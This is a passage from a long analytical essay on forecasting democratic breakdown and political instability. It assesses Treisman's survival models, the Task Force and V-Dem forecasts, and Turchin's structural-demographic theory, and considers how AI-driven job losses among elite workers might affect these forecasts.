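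Hardly any peacetime economy has shrunk that much in a year, so the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data behind the model. The formula also gives odd results for very fast growth. If AI raised American growth to 20% a year, the Polity model's estimate of the risk of breakdown would fall by more than three-quarters, regardless of how many people lost their jobs or who controlled the AI.

The estimates for earlier periods depend heavily on when American democracy is taken to have begun. V-Dem counts the United States as a democracy only from 1921, after women got the vote, so the country entered the Depression as a young democracy, and its estimated risk reached 1 in 8 in the 1930s. Polity dates American democracy from about 1800, and the risk estimated from its data peaks at about 1 in 25, around the Civil War and again in the Gilded Age.

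All of these numbers come from the draft. The abstract of Treisman's published 2023 article gives no figure for the United States. It also puts more weight on the "unseasoned institutions" of new democracies, while the draft's abstract mentioned only their economic characteristics. Estimates often change between draft and publication, so anyone who quotes 0.0004 should attribute it to the draft.

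### How well the predictions held up

To test the approach, Treisman fitted a much simpler model to data up to 1999. It had only two explanatory variables, income and state capacity (how well a government can carry out its policies). Treisman then calculated each democracy's risk of breakdown in every year from 2000 to 2018 and added up the risks to predict the total number of breakdowns.

| Dataset | Predicted breakdowns | Actual breakdowns | Ranking score |
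|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 | 0.76 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 | 0.82 |

The ranking score, known as the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case of breakdown had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without breakdown. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Three of the four predicted totals are very close to the actual ones, but on V-Dem's data the model predicted 19 breakdowns and there were 40. Treisman points out that adding growth, past breakdowns, years of democracy and the previous year's democracy score raises the V-Dem prediction to 46. But the same additions make the Polity and Lexical Index predictions too high, and a researcher who already knows the answer can usually find some set of variables that gives it, so the original result is more informative. Part of the gap could also come from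 V-Dem's count, if its experts have become harsher in their ratings, as Little and Meng suspect.

The test was also easier than a real forecast because Treisman used each country's actual income for every year up to 2018, which nobody knew in 1999. Predicting the total number of failures correctly is also weak evidence about the risk in the safest countries, because they contribute almost nothing to that total. Suppose that 30 democracies were as safe as the United States. At a risk of 0.04% a year, we would expect about 0.2 failures among them over 19 years (570 country-years). If the true risk were five times as high, we would expect just over one failure, and there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing none. The test therefore supports the claim that poor democracies fail more often than rich ones, but it can't distinguish an annual American risk of 1 in 2,500 from one of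 1 in 500.

Later events bear on only some of the American forecasts. V-Dem's 2025 downgrade of the United States bears on a fifth forecast in Treisman's draft, for the loss of liberal democracy. The draft charts that risk without stating a number, and describes the recent American risk as extremely low on every measure. On this measure, the event happened within seven years. The downgrade is not the event that Treisman gave a probability of 0.0007, because Nord and colleagues still class the country as an electoral democracy.

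The disputed downgrade of 2020 tested Polity's forecast even sooner. Of the other forecasts, Freedom House's 0.006 is the most exposed to the kind of damage V-Dem recorded in 2025, because Freedom House rates civil liberties as well as elections. The view Treisman gave in a November 2023 talk has held up better than the chart. Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* reports that he called the odds of an American breakdown extremely low but an erosion in the quality of democracy "still quite plausible".

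A forecaster can also update the V-Dem estimate by hand. The model includes the previous year's score on the electoral democracy index, and the American score fell by 0.10 in 2025. With everything else unchanged, a fall of that size multiplies the risk by about 3.7, which raises it from 0.07% a year to about 0.26%, or 2.5% over a decade.

This estimate is probably still too low. According to V-Dem, only 163 country-years in its dataset had a larger one-year fall on that index. But the survival model has no variable for the direction of change, so it gives the same estimate to a country that has just fallen to 0.74 as to a similar one that has just climbed there. Direction surely matters, even if V-Dem's 84% breakdown rate for declining democracies is far too high for a rich country, so a forecaster has to adjust the model's estimate for it by judgment.

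### The Task Force model and its decline

The best-known model of political instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. Jack Goldstone, who co-developed structural-demographic theory, led the 2010 paper that presented it, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. The researchers studied civil war outbreaks and democratic collapses from 1955 to 2003. They compared countries two years before such an event with countries that stayed stable, and looked for the smallest set of variables that distinguished the two groups.

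Goldstone's model used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. It classified more than 80% of cases correctly. Regime type was the strongest predictor, and the highest risk of instability was in partial democracies with factionalism, where rival groups compete for the state mainly to benefit their own side. Political institutions predicted instability better than economic conditions did in this model, whereas income is central in Treisman's analysis.

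Because instability is rare, most warnings from a model with 80% accuracy will be false. Suppose that 3 countries out of 160 are two years away from an outbreak of instability. A model that classifies 80% of each group correctly will flag two or three of these countries, along with about 31 of the 157 stable ones. Only about 7% of its warnings will be correct, but that is still several times the base rate of 2%, so the model is useful.

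The model's accuracy also didn't last. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the model over different periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the same years Goldstone and colleagues had set aside to test the model on cases they hadn't used to build it, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

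Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which brought down autocracies that had looked stable, explain only part of the decline. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

This finding is a serious problem for anyone using such a model to forecast ten years ahead. Goldstone and colleagues followed good practice by testing the model on new cases, but the results were misleading because the test covered only one, favorable period. Treisman's test also covers a single period. The Task Force model lost accuracy before AI had much to do with politics, so a forecaster should expect the relationships in these models to drift even if AI matters less than people think.

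### Forecasts for two years or six months

One response to drift is to forecast over shorter periods and refit the model often. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) did this for V-Dem in *Varieties of Forecasts*. They forecast "adverse regime transitions", or moves down V-Dem's four-step scale (liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy, closed autocracy). A country has about a 4% chance of such a transition in any two-year period.

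The models use more than 400 variables, on subjects from coups to ethnic politics, and the forecast is the average of three machine-learning methods. To imitate real forecasting, the researchers fitted the models to data up to 2009, used 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated the process. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports a ranking score of 0.85 for these test forecasts. On a stricter measure that penalizes false alarms, the models scored 0.45, while a forecaster who gave every country the base rate would score 0.04. Roughly speaking, a score of 0.45 means that almost half of the countries the models flagged went on to have a transition, averaged across stricter and looser thresholds for flagging a country.

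That is a large improvement on the base rate, but it may not have required 400 variables. Treisman refitted the simpler survival models to data up to 2017 and listed the 20 electoral democracies and 20 liberal democracies at greatest risk in 2019 and 2020. The lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed and all four of the liberal democracies that lost that status. Morgan and colleagues' lists had included three of the seven and three of the four. The simpler models caught only one more country in each group, and Treisman ran the comparison after the outcomes were known, so it doesn't show that they are better. But it suggests that a few variables contain most of the useful information.

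Simple models are also easier to adjust for the possible effects of AI. A forecaster who suspects that AI will weaken the link between wealth and democratic survival can move the income multiplier in Treisman's model closer to 1 and see how the estimate changes. An average of three machine-learning models can't be adjusted as easily, and V-Dem acknowledges that the complexity of its models makes it hard to tell which variables drive a prediction.

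The American downgrade in 2025 was an adverse regime transition by V-Dem's definition, but the online forecasts are for 2022 and 2023, so they don't show whether the models would have flagged it. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* also estimates the chance of a marked decline within two years in each of six areas, including elections, information and the way a country is governed. These estimates may suit questions about institutional breakdown better, because a country can suffer such a decline without changing regime.

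In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast only six months ahead. They counted any case in which a leader gained or lost power outside the country's own rules. This includes coups, successful revolts and assassinations, but also the resignation of Romania's prime minister during protests in 2012, which few people would call an upheaval. From March 2001 to March 2014 there were 45 such events in about 26,000 country-months, or one in every 580.

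An ordinary survival model gives every country some risk, even those like Sweden where nobody expects a coup. Beger and colleagues therefore used two equations. One estimates the probability that a country is at risk at all, using slow-changing traits such as wealth. The other estimates the hazard for at-risk countries, using fast-changing signs such as protests or public quarrels within the government. The forecast is the product of the two. If a country has a 50% chance of being at risk, and at-risk countries have a 2% hazard this month, its forecast is 1%.

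The researchers built seven models of this kind, each for a different explanation of why leaders fall, and one of them was a version of Goldstone's. They combined the seven into an ensemble, a weighted average that gave a model more weight if it predicted well between January 2010 and April 2012 and if its predictions differed from the others'. The ensemble's list for April to September 2014 had Ukraine, Bosnia, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand at the top. The researchers delivered the list on May 8, and the Thai army seized power two weeks later. Including Thailand was a good forecast, although the country had been in open crisis for months.

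Forty-five events are very few for seven models and about 200 candidate variables. In one of the seven models, leaders who had seized power irregularly appeared less likely to be at risk of irregular removal. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the estimate was too imprecise to mean much.

The idea of immunity is also partly circular. To fit the model, the researchers first had to label past cases. By convention, they counted a country as at risk if its period of stability had ended in an irregular change and as immune if that period hadn't ended yet. Beger and colleagues concede that some countries labeled immune may fail later, but say they know of no alternative.

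Even so, the distinction helps separate two ways AI might cause upheaval. AI might hasten the fall of leaders in countries that are already fragile, and data on past coups and revolts give forecasters a starting point. It might also put a country like Canada at risk for the first time. Beger and colleagues note that an unforeseen disaster could move Canada into the at-risk group within a year, but forecasters can't tell from their data how likely AI is to be that disaster.

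### Did the models miss the strain on rich democracies?

Sheri Berman's *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* criticizes the widespread assumption that America's wealth and old institutions made democratic erosion very unlikely. Berman cites Adam Przeworski, a leading scholar of democratic survival, who remarked that these advantages made the chance of collapse "practically zero". Berman argues that wealth protected democracy only as long as it produced a large middle class, social mobility and political divisions that cut across one another. If a country stays rich while losing those things, its income is no longer a good guide to its stability. The American Federation of Teachers' *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* adds that the research on the resilience of rich, old democracies dates from an era of coups, whereas today's threat comes from elected leaders.

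Treisman's draft also models coups and incumbent takeovers separately, which partly addresses the point about coups. In Polity's data, the income multiplier is 0.45 for coups and 0.56 for takeovers, so wealth seems to protect against both. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972 and are closer to present conditions, the multipliers are 0.46 and 0.65, but neither is precise enough to rule out that income has no effect.

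Berman's argument is harder to answer, because the models leave out much of what it describes. Treisman wanted to include polarization but found no reliable measure that covered enough countries and years. V-Dem measures polarization, but it rates the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994, and Treisman suspects that knowing which countries later collapsed influenced the raters. Leaving out such a measure was reasonable, but the resulting estimate for the United States does not account for one of the dangers that worry people most.

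Where Treisman could test the critics' explanations, they mostly did poorly. Democracy was, if anything, slightly less likely to fail in countries with higher income inequality, although the difference was not statistically significant. Falling public support for democracy was associated with later declines in electoral democracies but not in liberal ones. A study of Latin America had found that democracies were more likely to break down when political leaders lacked democratic norms, but the result disappeared when Treisman removed Argentina and Uruguay, where those leaders were mostly generals. These findings are fair objections to confident explanations of why democracies fail. They are weaker evidence that rich democracies are safe, because so few have failed that a real cause could easily go undetected.

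Another defense of the models is that a rare event doesn't refute a low probability. Treisman allows that Polity's 2020 coding may be correct and that "a very rare event" may have occurred. This reasoning is sound, because among 30 democracies with a yearly risk of 0.04% each, there is about a 20% chance that at least one fails within 19 years, and any that fails will have looked very safe beforehand.

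But a rare event is still evidence against a model that gave it a low probability. Suppose a rival model had put the American risk at 2% a year. If Polity's coding is correct and democracy failed in 2020, the rival gave that event 50 times the probability that Treisman's model did, and anyone previously undecided between them should now strongly prefer the rival. If the coding is wrong and democracy survived, the year provides almost no evidence either way, because survival was very likely under both models. It therefore takes many years of survival to offset the evidence that one failure can provide against a very low estimate.

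Longer records give the optimists some support. *Why Democracies Survive* reports that between 1920 and 2019, democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down after it, which is almost the reverse of V-Dem's 84%. The two counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions of backsliding, so a forecaster adjusting a survival model for a country's current decline could get very different results depending on which count they use.

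Experts who have commented since the American decline began have mostly avoided numbers. In *American Democracy is in Danger, but Not Dead* (March 2025), Knutsen saw a real threat of breakdown but also a good chance that democracy would survive. "A real threat" is hard to reconcile with odds of 1 in 1,400. Treisman was more cautious in a 2026 interview with Gultasli, *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, calling the weak resistance from Congress and some courts disappointing and saying it was too early to know whether American democracy was facing a challenge it would defeat or a gradual, long-term erosion.

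*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper by Djuve, describes models under development that make monthly forecasts for every country over the next three years, with separate models for coups, self-coups (in which a leader seizes extra powers), popular uprisings, and government-led liberalization. The data cover more than 230 years and over 2,000 regime changes, a much larger sample than 45 events. But if the causes of instability can shift within a decade or two, as Bowlsby and colleagues found, cases from as far back as 1830 may be of little use in forecasting events in 2030.

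## Theories of historical cycles as a source of forecasts

Survival models lose accuracy when the causes of instability change, but theorists of historical cycles think these causes hardly change. In their view, the same few pressures have made states break down for centuries, so a forecaster can learn something about the 2030s from England in the 1630s. If they are right, forecasters can use far more cases than the modern record provides. Structural-demographic theory is the best cyclical theory for testing this claim, because it has a published formula and the date of its main forecast has passed.

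### How the pressure builds

Goldstone developed the theory from a study of the English Civil War and compared revolutions to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly until a small event releases it. Nobody could have predicted that a Tunisian fruit seller would set himself on fire and start the Arab Spring, but the pressure beforehand may be measurable. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) describes how this pressure accumulates.

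The cycle starts with an oversupply of labor. When the supply of workers grows faster than demand, wages fall behind output per person. Population growth caused the oversupply in seventeenth-century England. In the United States, Turchin points to the baby boomers, women and immigrants who joined the workforce from the late 1960s, and to employers' growing hostility to unions. Young people with poor prospects also tend to gather in cities, where they are easier to organize.

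The output that workers don't receive goes to the people above them. Low wages make it easier for an ambitious or lucky commoner to get rich by employing others, so the elite grows. In Turchin's account, American elite numbers started to rise about 20 years after relative wages began to fall, in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But the number of Senate seats doesn't grow with the number of millionaires. Turchin calls the resulting surplus of aspirants "elite overproduction". Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who have the skills and contacts to turn popular anger against the government.

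The state is the third source of pressure. A government with large debts and little public trust is poorly placed to deal with either group. Sudden fiscal collapse helped set off the English Civil War and the French Revolution.

Some of Turchin's evidence for elite overproduction in America is good. The share of households worth more than $1 million, in constant dollars, rose from 2.9% in 1983 to 6.3% in 2007. Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Turchin reports that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54% between 2000 and 2010, but by 2008 it had grown by only 12%. Most of the increase came in the 2010 election, and the number fell again in 2012.

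### The political stress index

Turchin combines the three pressures in an index, adapted from one of Goldstone's:

Ψ = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

| Component | Formula | Source of the American figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential | (1/*w*) × share of people in cities × share aged 20–29 | *w* is production workers' pay divided by GDP per person |
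| Elite mobilization potential | *e*/ε | *e* is the elite's share of the population and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person; Turchin calculates both from wages |
| State fiscal distress | (national debt/GDP) × distrust | Distrust is the share of people telling Pew pollsters that they trust Washington only some of the time or never |

The full version also divides the elite term by the number of government jobs per person, but Turchin omits this step when that number is fairly stable.

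The elite's share changes according to the equation

d*e*/d*t* = μ₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

where *w*₀ is the wage level at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets how strongly movement in and out responds to wages. Average elite income is ε = (1 − λ*w*)/*e*, with λ, the share of the population in work, at about 0.5. In words, it is the output that workers didn't get, divided among the elite.

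The index is very sensitive because it multiplies its three components. Suppose relative wages fall from 0.8 to 0.7, the elite grows from 2% to 3% of the population, debt rises from 60% to 90% of GDP, and distrust rises from 60% to 75%. None of these figures changes by more than half, but mass mobilization potential rises to 1.14 times its old value, elite mobilization potential to 2.08 times and state fiscal distress to 1.88 times, so the index is about 4.5 times as high. If Turchin had averaged the components instead, the index would have risen by only 70%.

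Half of that increase comes from the elite's share, which ends up squared because it is the numerator of *e*/ε and also part of ε. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024) point this out in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, and their case study shows how badly it can distort the results. When they ran the model on Polish data from 1950 onward, it put 93% of Poles in the elite in the 1990s. Elite mobilization potential rose almost 200-fold, while mass mobilization potential barely moved, despite the Solidarity movement. The index still appeared to fit the theory, because it soared in the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as communism collapsed.

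Stachowiak and Pasek found that other reasonable starting values made the Polish elite negative, which is possible because nothing in the equation keeps the elite between 0% and 100% of the population. They also noticed that Turchin set μ₀ at 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, with little explanation. They suggest that the elite term, *e*, may instead measure resentment that builds up over years of low pay. That might explain why the index fits Poland, but it would remove elite overproduction from the most important part of the formula.

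Turchin drops constants from the formula because only relative changes over time matter, so no level of the index corresponds to a particular chance of breakdown. If the index doubles, a forecaster using the theory can infer that the danger has grown, but not by how much.

### The 2010 forecast and its assessment

In February 2010, Turchin predicted in a one-page letter to *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the following ten years. The prediction was bold because violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and Steven Pinker was about to publish a well-known book arguing that violence was in long-term decline.

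A decade later, Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. In the United States, both had spiked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then risen about tenfold by 2018. Britain followed the same pattern after 2010, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast was accurate.

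Turchin's forecast was correct as worded, but it was easy to satisfy because the letter gave no figure for how much instability would rise. Turchin published the details of the American model only in 2013. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans et al., 2017) applied the index to Britain when most of the decade was over.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive's reliability by comparing it with Turchin's own database of American political violence, and the two showed similar broad trends. But that database ends in 2010, so the comparison does not cover the rise that the forecast was about. If newspapers began reporting a larger share of protests in the 2010s, this check would not have detected the change.

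Turchin and Korotayev also left out the archive's counts of revolutions, purges and major government crises, because such events are too rare in mature democracies to show a trend. That was sensible statistically, but those events matter most to a forecaster of political upheaval. The increase they found was mostly in peaceful protest, which can be widespread without putting a regime in any danger. Demonstrations were five times as common as riots in the United States after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s.

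### How often "more unrest" comes true

The forecast would have failed only if unrest had stayed flat or fallen over the decade. Anything from a modest increase in marches to a civil war would have counted as a success.

If unrest is as likely to rise as to fall from one decade to the next, a forecast of more unrest succeeds half the time. Such a forecast is more likely to succeed after an unusually quiet period. Suppose the 2000s were the calmest of the six decades since 1950, and each decade's level is an independent draw from the same distribution. The next decade then has a one in seven chance of being calmer still, so a forecast of more unrest succeeds 86% of the time. In reality, quiet decades may well tend to follow quiet decades, which would lower the figure toward 50% or below.

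If the theory gave a rise a 90% chance, its success should have moved a reader who was undecided about it in 2010 to about 64% confidence, assuming a 50% chance of a rise if the theory was false. If that chance was 86%, the reader should have moved to only about 51%. The success is therefore modest evidence for the theory. A correct forecast of a tenfold increase would have been far stronger evidence, because hardly anyone else expected one.

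The simultaneous rise in five countries also supports the theory less than it seems to. Turchin and Korotayev note that earlier peaks of unrest came at different times in different countries, but that the pattern after 2010 was remarkably similar. The index measures pressures inside one country and leaves out foreign influences. When unrest rises at once in five countries with different wages, debts and elites, a shared cause such as the financial crisis or social media seems at least as plausible as five separate build-ups of internal pressure.

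Simply counting years gives the same prediction. Turchin, in *Age of Discord II*, summarizes a study of 1,590 violent political events in America between 1780 and 2010, which found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 on top of a much longer wave. Adding 50 years to the last peak gives 2020. Turchin and Korotayev say that counting years is the wrong way to forecast and that they left this cycle out of the model, but we can't tell from the prediction's success which method deserves the credit. *USA Beware 2020*, an Overcoming Bias blog post written before the predicted peak, gave the 50-year pattern about the right weight. It treated the pattern as a reason to expect mildly more instability, and noted that Turchin had found it in Roman and French history but not in Chinese. With only three peaks, the cycle could also be noise.

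### What the critics dispute

In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, Mounk accepts that frustrated graduates can destabilize a country. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made this case in 1968, using examples such as South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. But Mounk argues that America has no such surplus. Only about 5% of recent American graduates were unemployed, and recent graduates were no more likely than those three decades earlier to be in jobs that didn't need a degree.

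Mounk also complains that Turchin's definition of the elite shifts between people with high incomes and people who hold rare positions such as elected office. Mounk thinks the surplus doesn't exist under the first definition and has always existed under the second, because aspiring poets and professors have always outnumbered the places for them. Donald Trump's rise also fits the theory poorly, since most of his new voters were working class rather than would-be elites such as failed lawyers.

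The second half of this argument seems hasty. A surplus that has always existed can still grow, and a movement of working-class voters can have frustrated elites among its leaders, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But the complaint about definitions is fair. If "elite" can mean the top 1%, the top 10% or anyone with a degree, a researcher looking back at a crisis will usually find some group that had grown too large. Turchin also uses polarization in Congress as one of his proxies for elite competition, and that is close to the kind of trouble the theory is meant to predict.

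Few researchers have tried to find where structural-demographic theory fails. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed work in cliodynamics, Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history. Of 35 works on the theory, 16 applied it to a case and only two tested it. In one, Turchin and Korotayev assessed Turchin's own forecast. In the other, Georgescu tested the theory on industrialized societies and found conditions that limit how well it works outside farming economies, which is a concern for anyone hoping to apply it to an economy run partly by AI.

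### Generations, debts and the lifespans of empires

Other popular cycle theories are looser. In *The Fourth Turning* (1997), William Strauss and Neil Howe divide American history into cycles of roughly 80 to 90 years, about the length of a long life. Each cycle has four "turnings" of around 20 years, the last of which is a crisis. They date the cycles by generations, arguing that as people who remember the previous crisis die, a generation raised in safer times takes over and lets institutions decay. They count the Revolution, the Civil War, and the Depression with the Second World War as the main American crises, and they predicted that another would begin around 2005. Howe later dated its start to 2008.

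That was a decent prediction, but the theory gives no probability, and "crisis" covers everything from a financial crash to a world war. Three crises also give only two intervals, which are not very regular. The book starts the Revolutionary crisis in 1773, the Civil War crisis in 1860 and the Depression crisis in 1929, so the intervals are 87 and 69 years.

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a "big cycle" in *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order* (2021). Countries rise through education, trade and sound finances, then borrow too much, become unequal and fall into internal conflict. Dalio judges a country's position in the cycle by indicators such as debt and internal conflict rather than by counting years. Unlike the others, Dalio also gives a probability, putting the chance that the United States would slide into something like civil war within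 ten years at about 30%. That forecast could be scored if someone first defined "something like civil war". The 30% is mainly Dalio's judgment, informed by the cycle, so it isn't a base rate.

John Glubb, a British general who had commanded Jordan's army, argued in *The Fate of Empires* (1976) that empires last about 250 years. He listed eleven, with lifespans from 207 to 267 years. The regularity comes largely from his choice of dates. He counted the Roman Republic and the Roman Empire separately, ended the Roman Empire in AD 180, and ended the Ottoman Empire in 1570, although it survived until after the First World War.

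Glubb gives no probability either, and the list supports very different ones. If the hazard is constant, the average lifespan of about 238 years implies a 0.42% chance of falling each year, or 4% over a decade. But only one empire on the list lasted beyond 250 years, and it ended at 267. Taken literally, that makes the United States, which turned 250 in 2026, almost certain to fall by 2043. The fall of an empire is also the wrong event for most questions about regimes. Glubb dates the end of the British Empire to 1950, when Britain had lost India but still chose its leaders by the same rules.

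### Turning a cycle into a probability

A forecaster who thinks there is something in one of these theories can convert it into a multiplier on an ordinary base rate:

multiplier = rate of breakdown in high-stress periods ÷ rate of breakdown in all periods

An invented record of 2,000 country-years contains 40 breakdowns, a rate of 2% a year. A rule fixed in advance classes 500 of those years as high-stress, and 20 of the breakdowns happened in them. The rate in high-stress years is 4%, twice the overall rate, so the multiplier is 2. The rate in the other 1,500 years is about 1.33%, so their multiplier is 0.67.

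The survival model from Treisman's draft, updated by hand for the American decline in 2025, gives the United States a risk of about 0.26% a year, or about 2.5% over a decade. A multiplier of 2 for a high-stress period raises these to 0.52% and about 5%. If the forecaster is only 70% sure that the country is in such a period, the multiplier should be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 1.6, which gives about 4% over a decade. Even this estimate may count some evidence twice, because the survival model already includes economic growth and past breakdowns.

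Even if every breakdown happened in high-stress periods, any such multiplier could be no larger than one divided by the share of time those periods cover. Strauss and Howe's crises take up about a quarter of each cycle, so their multiplier can't exceed 4. By Mounk's account, Turchin's model gives America two eras of instability, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present. Those eras cover about half the time since 1780, so his multiplier can't be much above 2, and the base rate it applies to is small.

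Calculating the multiplier is harder, because it requires data on high-stress periods without a crisis. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. Nearly all are on the list because a crisis occurred. One partial exception is Britain in the Chartist period, when mass protest didn't bring down the state, and the study they cite for it is about why Britain stayed stable. A forecaster would need many more cases like that, along with ordinary quiet decades, for the division to give a meaningful result. Until then the multiplier is a guess, and a value between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the United States.

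### How past crises ended

Members of Turchin's circle have also studied what happens once a crisis begins. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a study by Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin, of 168 past crises in societies ranging from prehistoric to post-industrial. The consequences of a crisis were largely uncorrelated with one another, and Hoyer and colleagues concluded that there is no typical crisis.

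If one bad consequence is a poor predictor of the others, forecasters can't simply reuse a multiplier estimated from civil wars for regime collapse or the entrenchment of an autocrat.

The length of unstable periods is a little easier to use. Turchin and Korotayev report that periods of heightened instability and internal war have a median length of 10 to 15 years. If the current American episode began in 2020, it would have a roughly even chance of ending by sometime between 2030 and 2035, so a forecaster looking ten years ahead shouldn't apply the high-stress multiplier to every year. Doubling the risk for five years and then returning to 0.26% a year gives just under 4% for the decade, compared with 5% if the stress lasts throughout. But the estimate depends heavily on the start date, since an episode that began in 2010 would already have outlasted the median.

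Shared databases of past societies make counts like these possible, but the results depend on how researchers code missing evidence. One prominent study from Turchin's group was retracted because of this problem.

### AI and the surplus of educated workers

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay written after his 2023 book *End Times*, Turchin argues that AI will be more destabilizing than earlier machines because it threatens to replace people with advanced degrees, who know how to organize. Earlier machines replaced horses, whose number in America fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, but horses could not resist. Men without college degrees also lost ground, but they had few leaders to organize them.

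Turchin worries most about lawyers, partly because many revolutionaries, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, had trained as lawyers. America had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries had already split into two groups, with about a quarter of new graduates earning around $190,000 and about half around $60,000, often with large debts. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expects a "huge destabilizing shock" lasting perhaps a decade. Turchin writes that when societies have had large numbers of educated people without prospects, the usual result has been revolution, civil war or both.

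The claim depends heavily on the word "usual", which presumably describes societies that ended up in a database of crises and fits poorly with the finding that crises have no typical outcome. The 44% is also a share of tasks rather than jobs, and a lawyer who can do some tasks faster may keep the job or even find more clients.

A 2025 essay in Small Wars Journal also uses Turchin's theory to warn that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the whole country. In June 2025, Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* reported Turchin's view that the United States was in a "revolutionary situation", though the causes it quoted were the familiar ones of impoverishment, wealth extraction and conflict among elites. AI has made Turchin's forecast gloomier and given it a new mechanism, but none of these pieces gives a probability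 or a recalculated index, so there is still no new number to compare with the old one.

AI is hard to put into the index because the formula has no term for elite workers, such as lawyers, who lose their jobs. If AI raised GDP per person by half while workers' pay stayed flat, relative wages would fall by a third and mass mobilization potential would rise by half, as the theory intends, even though nobody had become poorer. But the formula calculates the size of the elite from ordinary workers' wages, so mass layoffs at law firms wouldn't register directly. A forecaster could count elite jobs instead, as Stachowiak and Pasek did for Poland, but then the layoffs would shrink the elite and could lower the index, just when Turchin's essay predicts the most danger. The index would need a separate count of people who expected elite jobs and didn't get them.

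The age structure of the American population, by contrast, favors stability. Replying to a reader of the essay, Turchin agreed that the most recent bulge of young Americans had peaked in the late 2010s and that the most volatile age group was now shrinking, but he said this was not the most important driver.

Mounk's criticism suggests that unemployment among recent graduates is a better signal to watch than the index. Mounk accepts that an extreme mismatch between education and jobs can destabilize a country, but denies that America has one. His figures on graduates date from around 2024, and AI could make them obsolete. If unemployment among recent American graduates rose from 5% toward the 20% he reports for young people in China, and stayed there, his main factual objection would be much weaker, and a forecaster would have good reason to raise the multiplier toward 2. If graduates kept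 finding work, Turchin's account would give little reason to raise it.

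## Testing a claimed historical pattern

A forecaster who asks whether AI will bring down governments will soon find claims about historical patterns. Some of these claims are that American violence peaks every 50 years, that rising powers usually end up at war with the powers they threaten, that no government survives once 3.5% of its people join the protests, and that no rich democracy has ever failed. A forecaster can turn any of these into a base rate in seconds, and a single memorable number is more attractive than the untidy counts in a dataset. The checks below take longer, but most need only public information.

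1. Find out whether anyone stated the pattern before seeing the data. A researcher who searches through enough history will find regularities that mean nothing, so a pattern found this way needs fresh evidence.
2. Count the independent cases. Ten wars among the same three powers contain less information than ten wars among strangers.
3. Find out who chose the cases, by what rule, and whether they already knew how each one ended.
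4. Look up how the researchers recorded cases for which they had no evidence.
5. Try the pattern on new cases, either later ones or ones from places its author didn't study.

A pattern that fails a check may still be true, but the forecaster should give it less weight and stay closer to the ordinary rate for that kind of event.

### How often chance produces a 50-year cycle

In Turchin's count, American political violence peaked near 1870, 1920 and 1970. Three peaks make only two gaps, so the evidence for a regular cycle is that the two gaps were about equally long. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a match would be by chance.

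Suppose peaks come at random, with the same small chance of one in every year. The gaps between them then follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare. For any number *r*, the chance that the second gap is less than *r* times the first is *r*/(1 + *r*). The chance that the second gap is within 20% of the first is therefore

1.2/2.2 − 0.8/1.8 = 0.545 − 0.444 ≈ 0.10

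A margin of 20% is fair because the dates are approximate. If each peak could be off by up to five years, a gap of 50 years could be anywhere from 40 to 60.

A one in ten coincidence would be mildly interesting if someone had picked this series in advance. But researchers can look at riots, strikes, assassinations, wages or bank failures in dozens of countries, and people will write about the series that matches. With ten independent series of three random peaks each, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

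Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the cycle, because two outbreaks of violence five years apart would probably count as one peak. If peaks must be at least 20 years apart and the average gap is 50 years, the chance of a match in a single series rises from 10% to about 23%. Ten series would then produce at least one match more than 90% of the time.

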